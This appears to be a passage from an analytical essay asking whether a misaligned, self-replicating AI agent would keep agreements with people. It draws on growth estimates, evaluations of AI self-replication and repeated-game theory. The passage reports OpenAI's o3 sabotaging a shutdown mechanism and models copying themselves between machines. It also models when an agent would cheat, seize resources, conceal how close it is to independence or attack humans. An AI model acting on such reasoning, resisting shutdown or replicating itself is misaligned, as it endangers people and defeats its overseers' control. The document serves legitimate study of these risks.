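People's work would be valuable to an agent in the first stage. AI would have made their mental work unnecessary but not their physical work, and Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise. In the second stage, people would keep only jobs where they had a strong comparative advantage. Eventually robots would outperform the best human workers at every physical task. So the agent's gain from cooperation might well increase for a while before it fell.

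Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. They first compare the value of what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. A factory worth $1 billion that produced $1 billion of new equipment a year could, in principle, pay for a second factory after one year. American manufacturing in 2022 produced a little under half the value of its buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this estimate to a year or less because AI might run the factories much better.

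Their other estimate starts with an imaginary humanoid robot that can do any physical job a person can. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works day and night and does twice as much per hour, so its work is worth six times as much, or $240,000. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because the robots would need new factories, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the expensive human engineers. They put less weight on this method. Their overall estimate is about a year in the body of the note and "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

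The robot calculation also implies a ceiling on wages. If the robot lasted, for illustration, five years, it would do $1.2 million worth of work for $100,000, excluding electricity and repairs. A person would have to accept about $3,300 a year, a twelfth of today's pay, to compete on cost.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because robots become easier to make as factories get more practice. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. On this pattern, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something would have to interrupt the growth. They expect the limit to be energy, and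 calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots if each used as much energy as a human body.

They think doubling times could fall to days or weeks before then. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do it in about six weeks, so rapid reproduction is physically possible for complicated things. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set. The biological comparison seems to me a weak guide to factories, since animals don't have to make computer chips to reproduce.

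The NASA team also calculated how fast its lunar factory could grow. If each unit took a year to build one copy, there would be 512 units after ten working years. If all the units worked together on each new one, the first copy would take a year, the next half a year and the next a third of a year, and there would be 12,367 units after ten years. The second calculation assumes the work can be divided perfectly among any number of machines, which would be difficult in a real factory.

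### How much the growth estimates assume

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a self-replicating economy could grow if labour were free. He explains in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that he also arrived at a doubling time of roughly a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum liked his work but commented that it shows an industrial explosion is possible and gives very little indication of how likely one is.

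Davidson and Hadshar's two methods and Binder's all give estimates of about a year. But all of them assume that machines have already replaced human labour, so their agreement is no evidence that this will happen.

Davidson and Hadshar's factory calculation also measures goods only by their dollar value. It treats a million dollars of car doors as equivalent to a million dollars of chipmaking equipment, though an agent that needs chips can't use the doors. The calculation assumes that factories can switch to making whatever the agent is short of, which is close to assuming closure. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturing, which would have to double as well.

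Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if some essential type of equipment improves more slowly than robots do, it could hold back everything else. Suppose robots could double every year but chip factories only every three years. Once the agent had used up its spare chips, it could double its working robots only every three years. By then it would no longer depend on people, but the explosion would be much slower than the estimate for robots suggests.

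They are less worried about raw materials, because shortages have never capped overall economic growth. Industries used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. Binder agrees that scarcity isn't a hard barrier, though he thinks thermodynamics limits the speed of physical growth. The historical argument is reasonable, but it comes from an economy in which people found the substitutes and had decades to do so. An economy that doubled every year would have to find new supplies much faster.

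People could also decide not to automate everything. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this but expect strong pressure to continue, because cheap physical labour could end hunger and would give rival states new weapons. Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, because a country that held back would risk being outgrown by one that didn't. If they are right, people might build most of the self-sufficient economy for their own reasons, before any misaligned agent had to.

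### Where things stand in late 2026

Researchers have tested self-replication much more thoroughly in software than in hardware. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, developed RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. The evaluations cover obtaining computing power and the agent's own files, starting a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

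Those evaluations simplify the real task. In the real world, an agent would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing, and AISI thought the models it tested were unlikely to manage this. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble starting copies and keeping them running. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

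In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed two studies of autonomous replication and rated the evidence "speculative". One study weakly supported the claim that current systems could replicate, and the other weakly opposed it. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself without human help through a realistic series of challenges, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and the results of newer tests are more worrying.

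In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that models had copied themselves between computers on a test network. But a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* thought the network was much easier to attack than a real company's would be. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë*, an Albanian news report on the same test, gives success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4. It adds that copies outside a laboratory would still need steady access to servers and a way to pay for them.

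Anthropic has since examined whether agents could do without data centres. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that small models could carry out the individual steps of spreading to ordinary internet-connected devices but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic warned that small models might complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, though it expected them to spread slowly. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian article, describes an experiment in which Anthropic successfully ran one model across 15 cheap consumer devices, though the model ran slowly.

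These tests bear on premise 3 only indirectly. An agent that spreads to other people's devices seizes computing power, but it isn't self-sufficient, because it relies on the owners to pay for electricity and replace the devices when they break. It needs their work but not their consent, much like the agent that forces a technician to do repairs. This kind of replication could still matter for premise 4, because people can't easily switch off an agent running in thousands of places.

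Progress with physical machines looks much slower. Davidson and Hadshar report that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025. Most of the robots they counted were social or companion robots, which would be of little use in a chip factory. Humanoid robots cost about $30,000–150,000 each. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% in a year, compared with earlier forecasts of 15–20%.

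The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, with people designing them, running the factories and supplying the parts. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about sixty years. If robots doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think they might once they could build each other, that increase would take about ten years.

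## Keeping agreements for the sake of later gains

An agent that needed ten years, or sixty, to build its own industrial economy would have to deal with people in the meantime and would have many chances to cheat them. It could, for example, take a delivery of parts and not pay. In the sale without a court, where R is 3, P is 1 and T is 5, both sides cheat if they will never meet again. But if they expect to keep meeting, a side that cheats can lose the profit on every later sale.

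### How patient the agent has to be

The simplest way to punish a cheat is a strategy called *grim trigger*: deal honestly until the other side cheats once, and never deal honestly with it again. Suppose people follow this strategy and the agent's discount factor is d. If the agent is always honest, it gets R in every round, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

If it cheats, it gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth

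T + dP / (1 − d)

Honesty is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For the sale, this threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so the agent stays honest if a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much to it as the same payoff now.

P is the value to the agent of a round in which nobody will trade with it, so P rises as the agent learns to supply itself. If P rises to 2.5, the agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

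| Agent's payoff without trade, P (illustrative) | Loss in each later round | Lowest discount factor that keeps it honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | None |

When P reaches 3, the agent does as well alone as it does by trading, so no amount of patience gives it a reason to be honest. P is still 1 for people, and they would still be willing to trade honestly with a discount factor of 0.5, but the agreement needs both sides to be willing.

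People could respond by offering the agent better terms. Suppose they accept a profit of 2.5 so that the agent gets 3.5. With P at 3, the agent now needs a discount factor of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and people need 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. Trade can therefore continue even after the agent could earn as much by itself as it did under the old terms, though people get less out of it.

Smaller and more frequent deliveries also help. An agent that values next month's payoff at half of today's would cheat on monthly deliveries once its P reached 2.5. But the same agent values tomorrow's payoff at about 98% of today's, so it would stay honest if people split each delivery into thirty daily ones. This works only while P is below 3, because at 3 or above the agent would lose nothing from a boycott.

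The condition also assumes that people notice cheating immediately. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, a set of lecture slides, points out that this is a common assumption in models of repeated games and asks what happens if news travels slowly. If the agent can cheat for k rounds before anyone reacts, the condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

A delay of five rounds raises the discount factor the agent needs from 0.5 to 0.87 when P is 1, and from 0.8 to 0.96 when P is 2.5. An agent that is good at hiding fraud may therefore stop being honest well before it becomes self-sufficient.

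### The folk theorem

Cooperation under grim trigger is one case of a more general result, the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) shows that if players are patient enough, the threat of going back to the one-round outcome forever can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to the one-round outcome.

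In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) allowed harsher punishments. Each player has a *reservation value*, the lowest payoff the others can hold it down to. They proved that two players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each more than its reservation value. After someone cheats, both players hold each other down for a fixed number of rounds, then go back to cooperating. A player who doesn't carry out the punishment is punished in turn. This makes the threat more believable, since people who lose sales by boycotting an agent may otherwise be tempted to start selling to it again.

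The theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but they can also cheat each other forever, because neither gains by being honest alone. It also covers some very unequal relationships. If the agent pays for only every second delivery, it averages 4 a round and people average 1.5, which is still better than the 1 they would get without trade. Patient people might put up with this indefinitely, so a stable relationship with an agent could include regular theft.

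As the agent becomes more self-sufficient, its reservation value rises, and the theorem guarantees people less. They can still keep an agreement going, but only if the agent gets more from it than it could make alone.

An agreement that would fail by itself may survive if people link it to another one. Conitzer gives the example of two people who sit on the same two committees. They can sustain cooperation if each of them chairs one committee and they treat their work on both as a single relationship, but not if they treat the committees separately or if one person chairs both.

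An agent might be in a similar position if it no longer needed human technicians but still needed a chip part that only people made. Suppose its P is 3 for repairs and 1 for parts, with the other payoffs as before. If people stop all trade after any cheating, the agent gains 4 by cheating on both agreements at once and loses 2 in every later round. It stays honest on both if its discount factor is at least 0.67, although the repair agreement alone would give it no reason to. The technicians would depend on the part makers to join their boycott.

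### Trade against attack

Salib and Goldstein rely on courts to prevent cheating in individual sales. If the agent takes a delivery and doesn't pay, the seller sues and recovers the price. In their model, each side then ends up with 2, less than the 3 it gets from an honest sale, so both sides keep their word even if they will never meet again.

But a court couldn't enforce an agreement not to attack. If the agent broke the agreement and won, there would be no working courts left, and perhaps nobody to bring a case. A court couldn't enforce the agreement after people had destroyed the agent, either. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether ordinary trade could be valuable enough to make both sides avoid war.

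They combine the sale with their standoff between people and AI. In each round, both sides choose whether to trade or attack. If both trade, each gets 3 and they play another round. If either attacks, the game ends with the payoffs of the standoff. A side that attacks while the other trades gets 5,000, and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. Each side's total keeps growing as long as they trade, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both do best by keeping the peace.

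Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this is a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. A side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. They argue that trade is still the rational choice because its payoff is so much higher, and they appeal partly to *risk dominance*. In a game like this, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better if the other side is equally likely to trade or attack.

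At 1,667 rounds, trade fails that test. If people are equally likely to attack or keep the peace, attacking brings the agent an average of 3,000, while trading brings half of 5,001, or about 2,500. For trade to be the better choice, the agent would need to be 99.9% sure that people would keep the peace. Trade passes the test only when it is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds. If it were worth 10,000, the agent would need to be only 17% sure. The conclusion is therefore more secure if both sides expect a very long relationship. Salib and Goldstein accept that coordination is harder when the payoffs are closer together.

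### What an attacker keeps

In an appendix, Salib and Goldstein solve a smaller version with three rounds, working backwards from the last. Each round of trade adds 4 to both sides' totals. A side that attacks a trading partner gets 10, and if both attack, each gets 2. In the last round, a side that has already traded twice has 8. It would end with 12 by trading again and 10 by attacking, so it trades. Knowing this, both sides also trade in the first two rounds.

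The result depends on the assumption that the attacker's 10 is its total for the whole game, replacing the 8 it has already earned. If the attacker kept its 8, it would end with 18, and both sides would attack in the last round. Each would then do better to attack in the second round than to wait, and the same would be true in the first, so peace would fail immediately.

The assumption is hard to defend for some gains. If the prime-number agent had traded vaccines for computing time and used the time to find primes, attacking people would not make it lose the primes. People who had taken the vaccines would stay immune. An attack could destroy goods still in storage, such as spare chips, but the attacker might protect its own.

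The count of 1,667 rounds has the same weakness because it includes all earnings since the first sale. An agent that keeps its past earnings whether or not it attacks has no reason to consider them when deciding. It should compare the gain from attacking with the gains from future trade. Peace is always better if trade will go on forever and later payoffs are worth as much as present ones, but if later payoffs are worth less, the gains from trade may never match the gain from attacking.

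### The effect of discounting

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the model and say that including it would generally just add rounds before trade became the better choice. This is true if both sides are patient enough. With a discount factor of 0.9999, trade takes 1,824 rounds to overtake attack, and with 0.9995 it takes 3,583.

But an endless stream of 3 a round is worth only 3 / (1 − d). At a discount factor of 0.999, this is 3,000, so trade never reaches 5,000 however long it lasts. The lowest discount factor at which it can do so comes from setting the two equal:

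3 / (1 − d) = 5,000, so d = 0.9994

We can also get this number by calculating what the agent loses if it postpones its attack for one round. At a discount factor of 0.9994, the delay reduces the value of the attack by 0.0006 × 5,000 = 3, which equals what the agent earns by trading in that round. A less patient agent loses more than 3 by waiting, so it does better by attacking at once.

Whether 0.9994 is a demanding requirement depends on how often the two sides trade.

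| One sale worth 3 every… (illustrative) | Value of a year's trade | Lowest yearly discount factor that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,095 | 0.80 |
| Week | 156 | 0.97 |
| Month | 36 | 0.993 |

With daily sales, a successful attack is worth about four and a half years of trade, and the agent refrains from attacking if it values a payoff a year away at no less than 80% of the same payoff today. With monthly sales, the attack is worth well over a century of trade, and almost any impatience makes the agent prefer to attack. Splitting one large sale into many small ones doesn't make attacking less attractive, because the year's trade is worth the same.

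An agent with long-term goals may still fall short of a yearly discount factor of 0.80, because the discount factor also has to include the chance that there will be no next round. In one example, Conitzer labels the discount factor as the probability that the game continues. Salib and Goldstein observe that software companies routinely replace old versions of their products. Suppose an agent doesn't mind waiting at all, but has a 50% chance each year of being retired by its developer. Its daily discount factor is then about 0.998, and all its future trade is worth only about 1,580. If it could really gain 5,000 by attacking, it would have no reason to wait.

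People also need a reason to keep the peace, and they don't act as one group. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI company that shuts down a misaligned system gets most of the benefit, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. The company might therefore break a peace that people as a whole would be better off keeping.

Salib and Goldstein cite two studies as evidence that trade reduces violence. Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence about human groups, but we can infer little from it about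 an agent whose P is rising towards R, because none of those groups could copy its workers, and few could expect to do without their trading partners in every industry.

### If seized resources grow

Even a perfectly patient agent might prefer to attack early if it could invest what it took. Suppose it wants to have as many resources as possible in some distant year. If it seizes 5,000 and invests them at 0.06% a day, or about 24% a year, it earns 3 on the first day, the same as it would have earned by trading. At any higher return, it does better to seize the resources, provided the gain from trade stays at 3 a day.

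Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots might double every year, which is a return of about 0.19% a day. Invested at that rate, 5,000 would earn about 9.50 on the first day, more than three times what the agent gets from trade. Rapid growth therefore has the same effect as impatience, because resources acquired early have more time to multiply.

If the daily gain from trade also doubled every year, the two kinds of growth would cancel out, and trade would again overtake attack after 1,667 days. But Restrepo's model, in which labour's share of income falls towards zero, gives a reason to doubt that trade in human labour would grow that fast.

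People's property could grow too. If people invested their 5,000 as well as the agent could, it would be worth 10,000 after a year, so the agent could trade for another year and then seize the larger amount. Growth therefore gives the agent a reason to seize the resources early only if it can invest them much better than people can, or if they would become harder to take later. Otherwise, growth could give the agent a reason to keep the peace for a long time, but not forever.

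### Backups and independence

Copying affects both sides of the grim-trigger condition. An agent with backups is more likely to survive until the next round, so its discount factor rises and it has more to gain from a good relationship. But if its copies can also do the work it used to buy from people, its P rises too, so it loses less if the relationship ends.

Suppose the discount factor is the agent's patience multiplied by its chance of surviving to the next round. Its patience stays at 0.98, and T and R are still 5 and 3. The agent starts on a single server and has only a 50% chance of surviving each round, because of accidents unrelated to how it treats people.

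| Stage (illustrative) | Chance of survival | Discount factor | P | Discount factor needed | Stays honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| A few backups | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Does some of its own repairs | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Makes nearly all it needs | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 0.95 | No |
| More backups | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 0.95 | Yes |
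| Makes all it needs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 3 | None | No |

When the agent runs on a single server, it cheats because it doesn't expect to last long enough to benefit from a good reputation. Backups make it honest, and it stays honest after learning to do some repairs. It starts cheating again when it can make almost everything it needs, but stops if it gets more backups. In the last row, backups no longer help because the agent loses nothing when people refuse to trade with it.

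If agents can back themselves up long before they can operate without people, as the evidence so far suggests, there could be a long period in which they expect to survive but still need human help. This is one of the better reasons to expect cooperation to last for a while.

Backups have a similar effect on the choice between trade and attack. If they reduced the agent's yearly chance of being lost from 50% to 5%, the value of its future daily trade would rise from about 1,580 to about 21,000, well above the 5,000 it could seize. But if the agent could still make 2.9 a day by itself after seizing the 5,000, trade would be worth only an extra 0.1 a day, or about 700 in total, and the agent would do better to attack.

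This argument assumes that the agent cares what happens to its copies. The prime-number agent would, since a backup can find primes just as well as the original. A backup would not make an agent more patient if the agent valued only its own running process. The agent's relationship with people also has to survive along with the agent. If a restored copy has lost its records, or people refuse to treat it as the same party, it may not benefit from the original's honesty.

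Backups also make an agent harder to switch off, but grim trigger doesn't depend on switching it off, because it punishes cheating only by ending honest trade.

### When both sides know the end date

So far, the agent has always had some chance of another round. Suppose instead that it is building a chip factory that will open after ten rounds, and both sides know it will need nothing from people after that. In the tenth round, neither side has any later trade to lose, so both cheat. In the ninth, each side knows the other will cheat in the tenth whatever happens, so neither gains anything by being honest and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails in the first.

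Game theorists call this *unravelling*. As Fudenberg and Maskin explain, if both sides of a prisoner's dilemma know the number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to cheat in every round, however many there are. In theory, then, a factory that will open in a thousand rounds damages cooperation as much as one that will open in ten.

Courts could prevent unravelling in ordinary sales, where each contract would be enforceable by itself, but not in the decision to attack. On the last day of useful trade, each side would get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful partner and 3 by trading. If both expected an attack that day, each would prefer to attack the day before, because it could get 5,000 by attacking then, but only 3 from one more sale and 1,000 from the war that followed if it waited. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. The three-round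 game in their appendix avoids the problem only because an attacker loses its earlier gains.

Cooperation can survive if nobody knows when the factory will open. Suppose there is a 10% chance after each round that the agent will no longer need people, so the relationship lasts ten rounds on average. With a patience of 0.95, the agent's discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is above the 0.5 it needs when P is 1. Both sides can therefore stay honest until the end, whereas they would cheat from the start if they knew the relationship would last exactly ten rounds.

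This protection weakens as independence approaches. If P has risen to 2.5, the agent needs a discount factor of 0.8, so it stays honest only while the chance that there will be no next round is below about 16%. The protection also requires open-ended uncertainty. If both sides know that the factory will open between the fifth round and the fifteenth, the fifteenth is the last possible round, and the agreement can unravel backward from there.

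Nobody knows when an agent could become independent of people, as the gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts shows. But an agent building its own factories might have a much better idea than its human trading partners. If it kept this to itself, people would have no reason to stop trading early, and the agent could keep its agreements until shortly before it became independent. People would benefit from the trade but get little warning of its end. If they did work out the date, they might decide to attack first.

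### Why agreements may hold until late

The unravelling argument predicts more cheating than usually happens. Fudenberg and Maskin note that anecdotes and experiments suggest people often cooperate in games with a large but fixed number of rounds. One explanation, which they credit to the economists David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, is that players aren't sure what their opponents want or might do. Even a small chance that the other side will honour the agreement for as long as you do can make it worth acting honestly to keep its trust.

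Suppose two rounds are left, the agent values later gains as much as immediate ones, and people will be honest in the current round. If the agent cheats now, it gets 5, then 1 after people retaliate, for a total of 6. If it is honest now and cheats in the last round, it gets 3, then 5 if people are still honest or 1 if they aren't. Waiting is better if there is more than an even chance that people will still be honest in the last round. In a longer game, a much smaller chance can be enough, because the agent can gain from more rounds of honest dealing.

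The same could apply to people dealing with an agent. They might think it misaligned but be unable to rule out that its training had made it keep promises for their own sake. An agent that did not value promises in this way could then profit by imitating one that did. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, in a long enough game, even a tiny chance of unusual behaviour can sustain almost any outcome the folk theorem allows. But the outcome depends on the kind of unusual behaviour the players think possible, so their result is a poor guide to what any particular agent would do.

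Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, consider another way to sustain cooperation in a game with a last round. If cooperating makes cheating less and less attractive to the players, they may eventually have no wish to cheat even in the last round. They can then cooperate from the first round, because each can punish early cheating by refusing to cooperate later.

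Human partners may come to like each other in this way. An agent that gives human welfare no weight might never come to like people, but it could design its factories around parts that people make, so that losing the supply would harm it more every year. It would have little reason to do this if it expected to leave, so people might learn something about its plans by watching whether it builds machines that need human-made parts.

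## Punishment and reputation when one party can copy itself

Under grim trigger, the only punishment for cheating is the end of trade, which does no harm to an agent that can manage alone. Courts can also take a cheat's money, other traders can refuse to deal with it, and the police can lock it up. Premise 4 is that the agent would have nothing to fear from any of these penalties. When people punish each other, they assume that the culprit has one body and one name, will suffer from the penalty, and is too weak to resist everyone else. A self-replicating agent might meet none of these conditions.

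### Finding the culprit

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small, cheap models to probe nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because something in this swarm used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, nobody claims the agent named in the logs, and every surviving system says it followed instructions.

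The law could hold an AI agent's owner responsible for what the agent does. Arbel and colleagues think this is often right but not enough. If an employee of a supermarket chain went on a killing spree, nobody would want the law to punish only the chain. An owner can't check every decision an agent makes, since the point of having an agent is to avoid making those decisions. A misaligned agent that has escaped from its developer may have no owner.

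So the penalty has to affect the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues argue that it only has to get in the way of the agent's goal, even if the agent feels no pain or fear. If a court takes 1,000 chip-hours from the prime-number agent, the agent finds fewer primes, so it has a reason to avoid the penalty.

### How many copies the penalty reaches

Suppose all of an agent's copies want the same thing and don't care which of them achieves it. Cheating leaves the agent worse off if

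gain < chance of detection × loss × share of copies the penalty reaches

The loss is what the agent would suffer if the penalty reached every copy. In this illustration, the gain is 10, the chance of detection is 0.5 and the loss is 100.

| Share of copies the penalty reaches (illustrative) | Expected loss | Does a gain of 10 make cheating worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | No |
| Half | 25 | No |
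| One in five | 10 | Makes no difference |
| One in twenty | 2.5 | Yes |
| One in a hundred | 0.5 | Yes |

A harsher penalty can't always fix this. If the agent has 100 units of property spread evenly over 100 copies, the copy that gets caught owns only 1 unit, and a court can't take more than that. Human businesses have divided their property in the same way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi hit a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and the court held that this alone was not enough to make him pay personally. Setting up ten companies takes some money and paperwork, but an agent can copy itself in minutes.

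The effect of a penalty also depends on what it takes away. If people delete one copy but let the agent keep the chips, it can load a backup and lose very little. If they confiscate the chips, it can run one copy fewer until it replaces them. Since a copy can't run without chips, it makes more sense to measure the share in the formula by chips and money than by the number of copies. Hidden files would help the agent only if it later found new chips to run them on.

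Some current systems may respond differently to deletion if they have copies, but the evidence is slight. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would stop researchers from switching them off, and OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies, but the models may just have been responding to more dramatic wording.

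### Holding all the copies liable

The law could punish all the copies together, but this makes sense only if they share a goal. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two people. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will even help to confuse the court by confessing to Betty's crimes, and she will give Betty her own property before anyone can seize it. The law should then treat the twins as one party and hold both responsible for what either does.

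Copies of the prime-number agent resemble the second pair. If people can hold all 100 copies liable, the expected loss rises from 0.5 to 50 and cheating stops being worthwhile. But the court also has to find what the copies own. If it can reach only a tenth of their property, the expected loss is 5, and the agent still gains by cheating.

Joint liability works badly for copies that each care only about their own success. Suppose people shut down all 100 copies if they catch any one of them cheating, and each copy has a 5% chance of cheating and getting caught. An honest copy then has only about a 0.6% chance of avoiding shutdown, because all of the other 99 would have to avoid getting caught too. Since honesty gives it almost no protection, it has little reason not to cheat. People therefore need to know what the copies want before they can choose the right rule, and the copies may have good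 reasons to mislead them.

To avoid this problem, Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a company owned by people but managed by AI systems. The company would hold its own property, including computing power, and would act only through a secure digital certificate. Anything an AI did with the certificate would count as the company's action, so the company could not blame a rogue copy. Whoever controlled the certificate would have a strong reason to share full control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies that chose badly would lose their property and close. Over time, the surviving companies would each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals, and courts would not have to work out each copy's goals.

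This could make penalties reach much further, but a court still couldn't take more than the company had. If the company owns 100 units and has a 50% chance of getting caught, its expected loss is at most 50, so it can expect to profit from any fraud worth more than that. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the human owners in some cases, such as when an owner left the company with too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. That gives owners a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't deter an agent that doesn't care what happens to its owner.

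An agent could also keep its property outside the company. Arbel and colleagues expect that sellers of computing power would rather deal with a registered company, because they could sue it if it didn't pay. They would eventually make registration compulsory, since some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity and accident victims can't choose whose machine harms them. Registration would give people leverage over an agent that has to buy its chips, but much less over one that makes its own, because there would be no seller to ask for proof of registration.

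### Starting again under a new name

Reputation can deter cheating without a court. If traders share information, an agent that cheats one of them can lose business from all the others. In *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a post by Aleatha Parker-Wood observing that shaming and ostracism depend on the wrongdoer having to deal with the group again. An agent that can return under a new name can deal with the group again without being recognized as the wrongdoer.

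Internet users have been able to escape a bad reputation by changing names for decades. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this as a prisoner's dilemma in a large population. (This is Eric Friedman, not the Friedman who proved the early folk theorem.) In each round, players meet at random and can look up what their partner has done under its current name. Some players leave and new ones arrive, and anyone can come back as a newcomer under a new name. Players also occasionally cheat by mistake.

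People in this situation can't treat newcomers well and known cheats badly, because every cheat would come back as a newcomer. They can keep each other honest if newcomers *pay their dues*, which means putting up with bad treatment until they have earned a good name. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. Occasional mistakes rule out harsher arrangements. A threat to end all trade after a single theft might keep everyone honest, but someone would soon make a mistake and trade would end.

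In the earlier sale example, suppose newcomers must make their first delivery unpaid. An established agent that cheats gets 5 instead of 3, then re-enters as a newcomer and gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. It stays honest if its discount factor is at least 0.67. The payoffs are illustrative, but they show how an unpaid first delivery can replace a permanent boycott that nobody could enforce.

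An agent that can copy itself could get around this by making the free delivery in advance. Suppose it has enough work for only one trader at a time. While one copy trades under an established name, a second builds up a new name. Giving away one delivery leaves the second copy with 0 instead of the 1 it would get by not trading, so the agent gives up 1 to build the spare reputation. Cheating under the old name brings it an extra 2, so it can cheat, switch to the spare name and still gain overall. Requiring three free deliveries would be enough to stop this, but an honest person starting a first business would also have to make them.

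*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the model, describes two alternatives, one of which is to charge for each new name. A fee of more than 2 would stop the agent from changing names after a single sale, so established traders could treat newcomers fairly. But poorer newcomers might not be able to afford the fee, and it would not protect anyone against an agent that spent years making small honest sales before committing one large fraud.

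The other option is to commit each participant to a single name. A government can do this for people by checking that each applicant has a different body. AI agents have no bodies to check, so Arbel and colleagues would tie each company to an identifiable human owner. They also expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage agents from setting up thousands of them. An agent might still pay people to pose as owners, and it would need only a few such people if each could own many companies.

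Copying can also make a reputation more valuable, because one copy's cheating tells us something about every other copy, while one person's cheating tells us little about anyone else. If customers could verify which model they were dealing with, 1,000 copies would share one reputation. If one copy gained 2 by cheating, each of the others could then lose 2 in every later round, so all the copies would have to be honest to keep trading. But outsiders would have to know that the copies were still alike. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) points out that each copy can diverge from the others, so after a fraud the rest could claim, perhaps truthfully, that they had changed.

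### Rough equality

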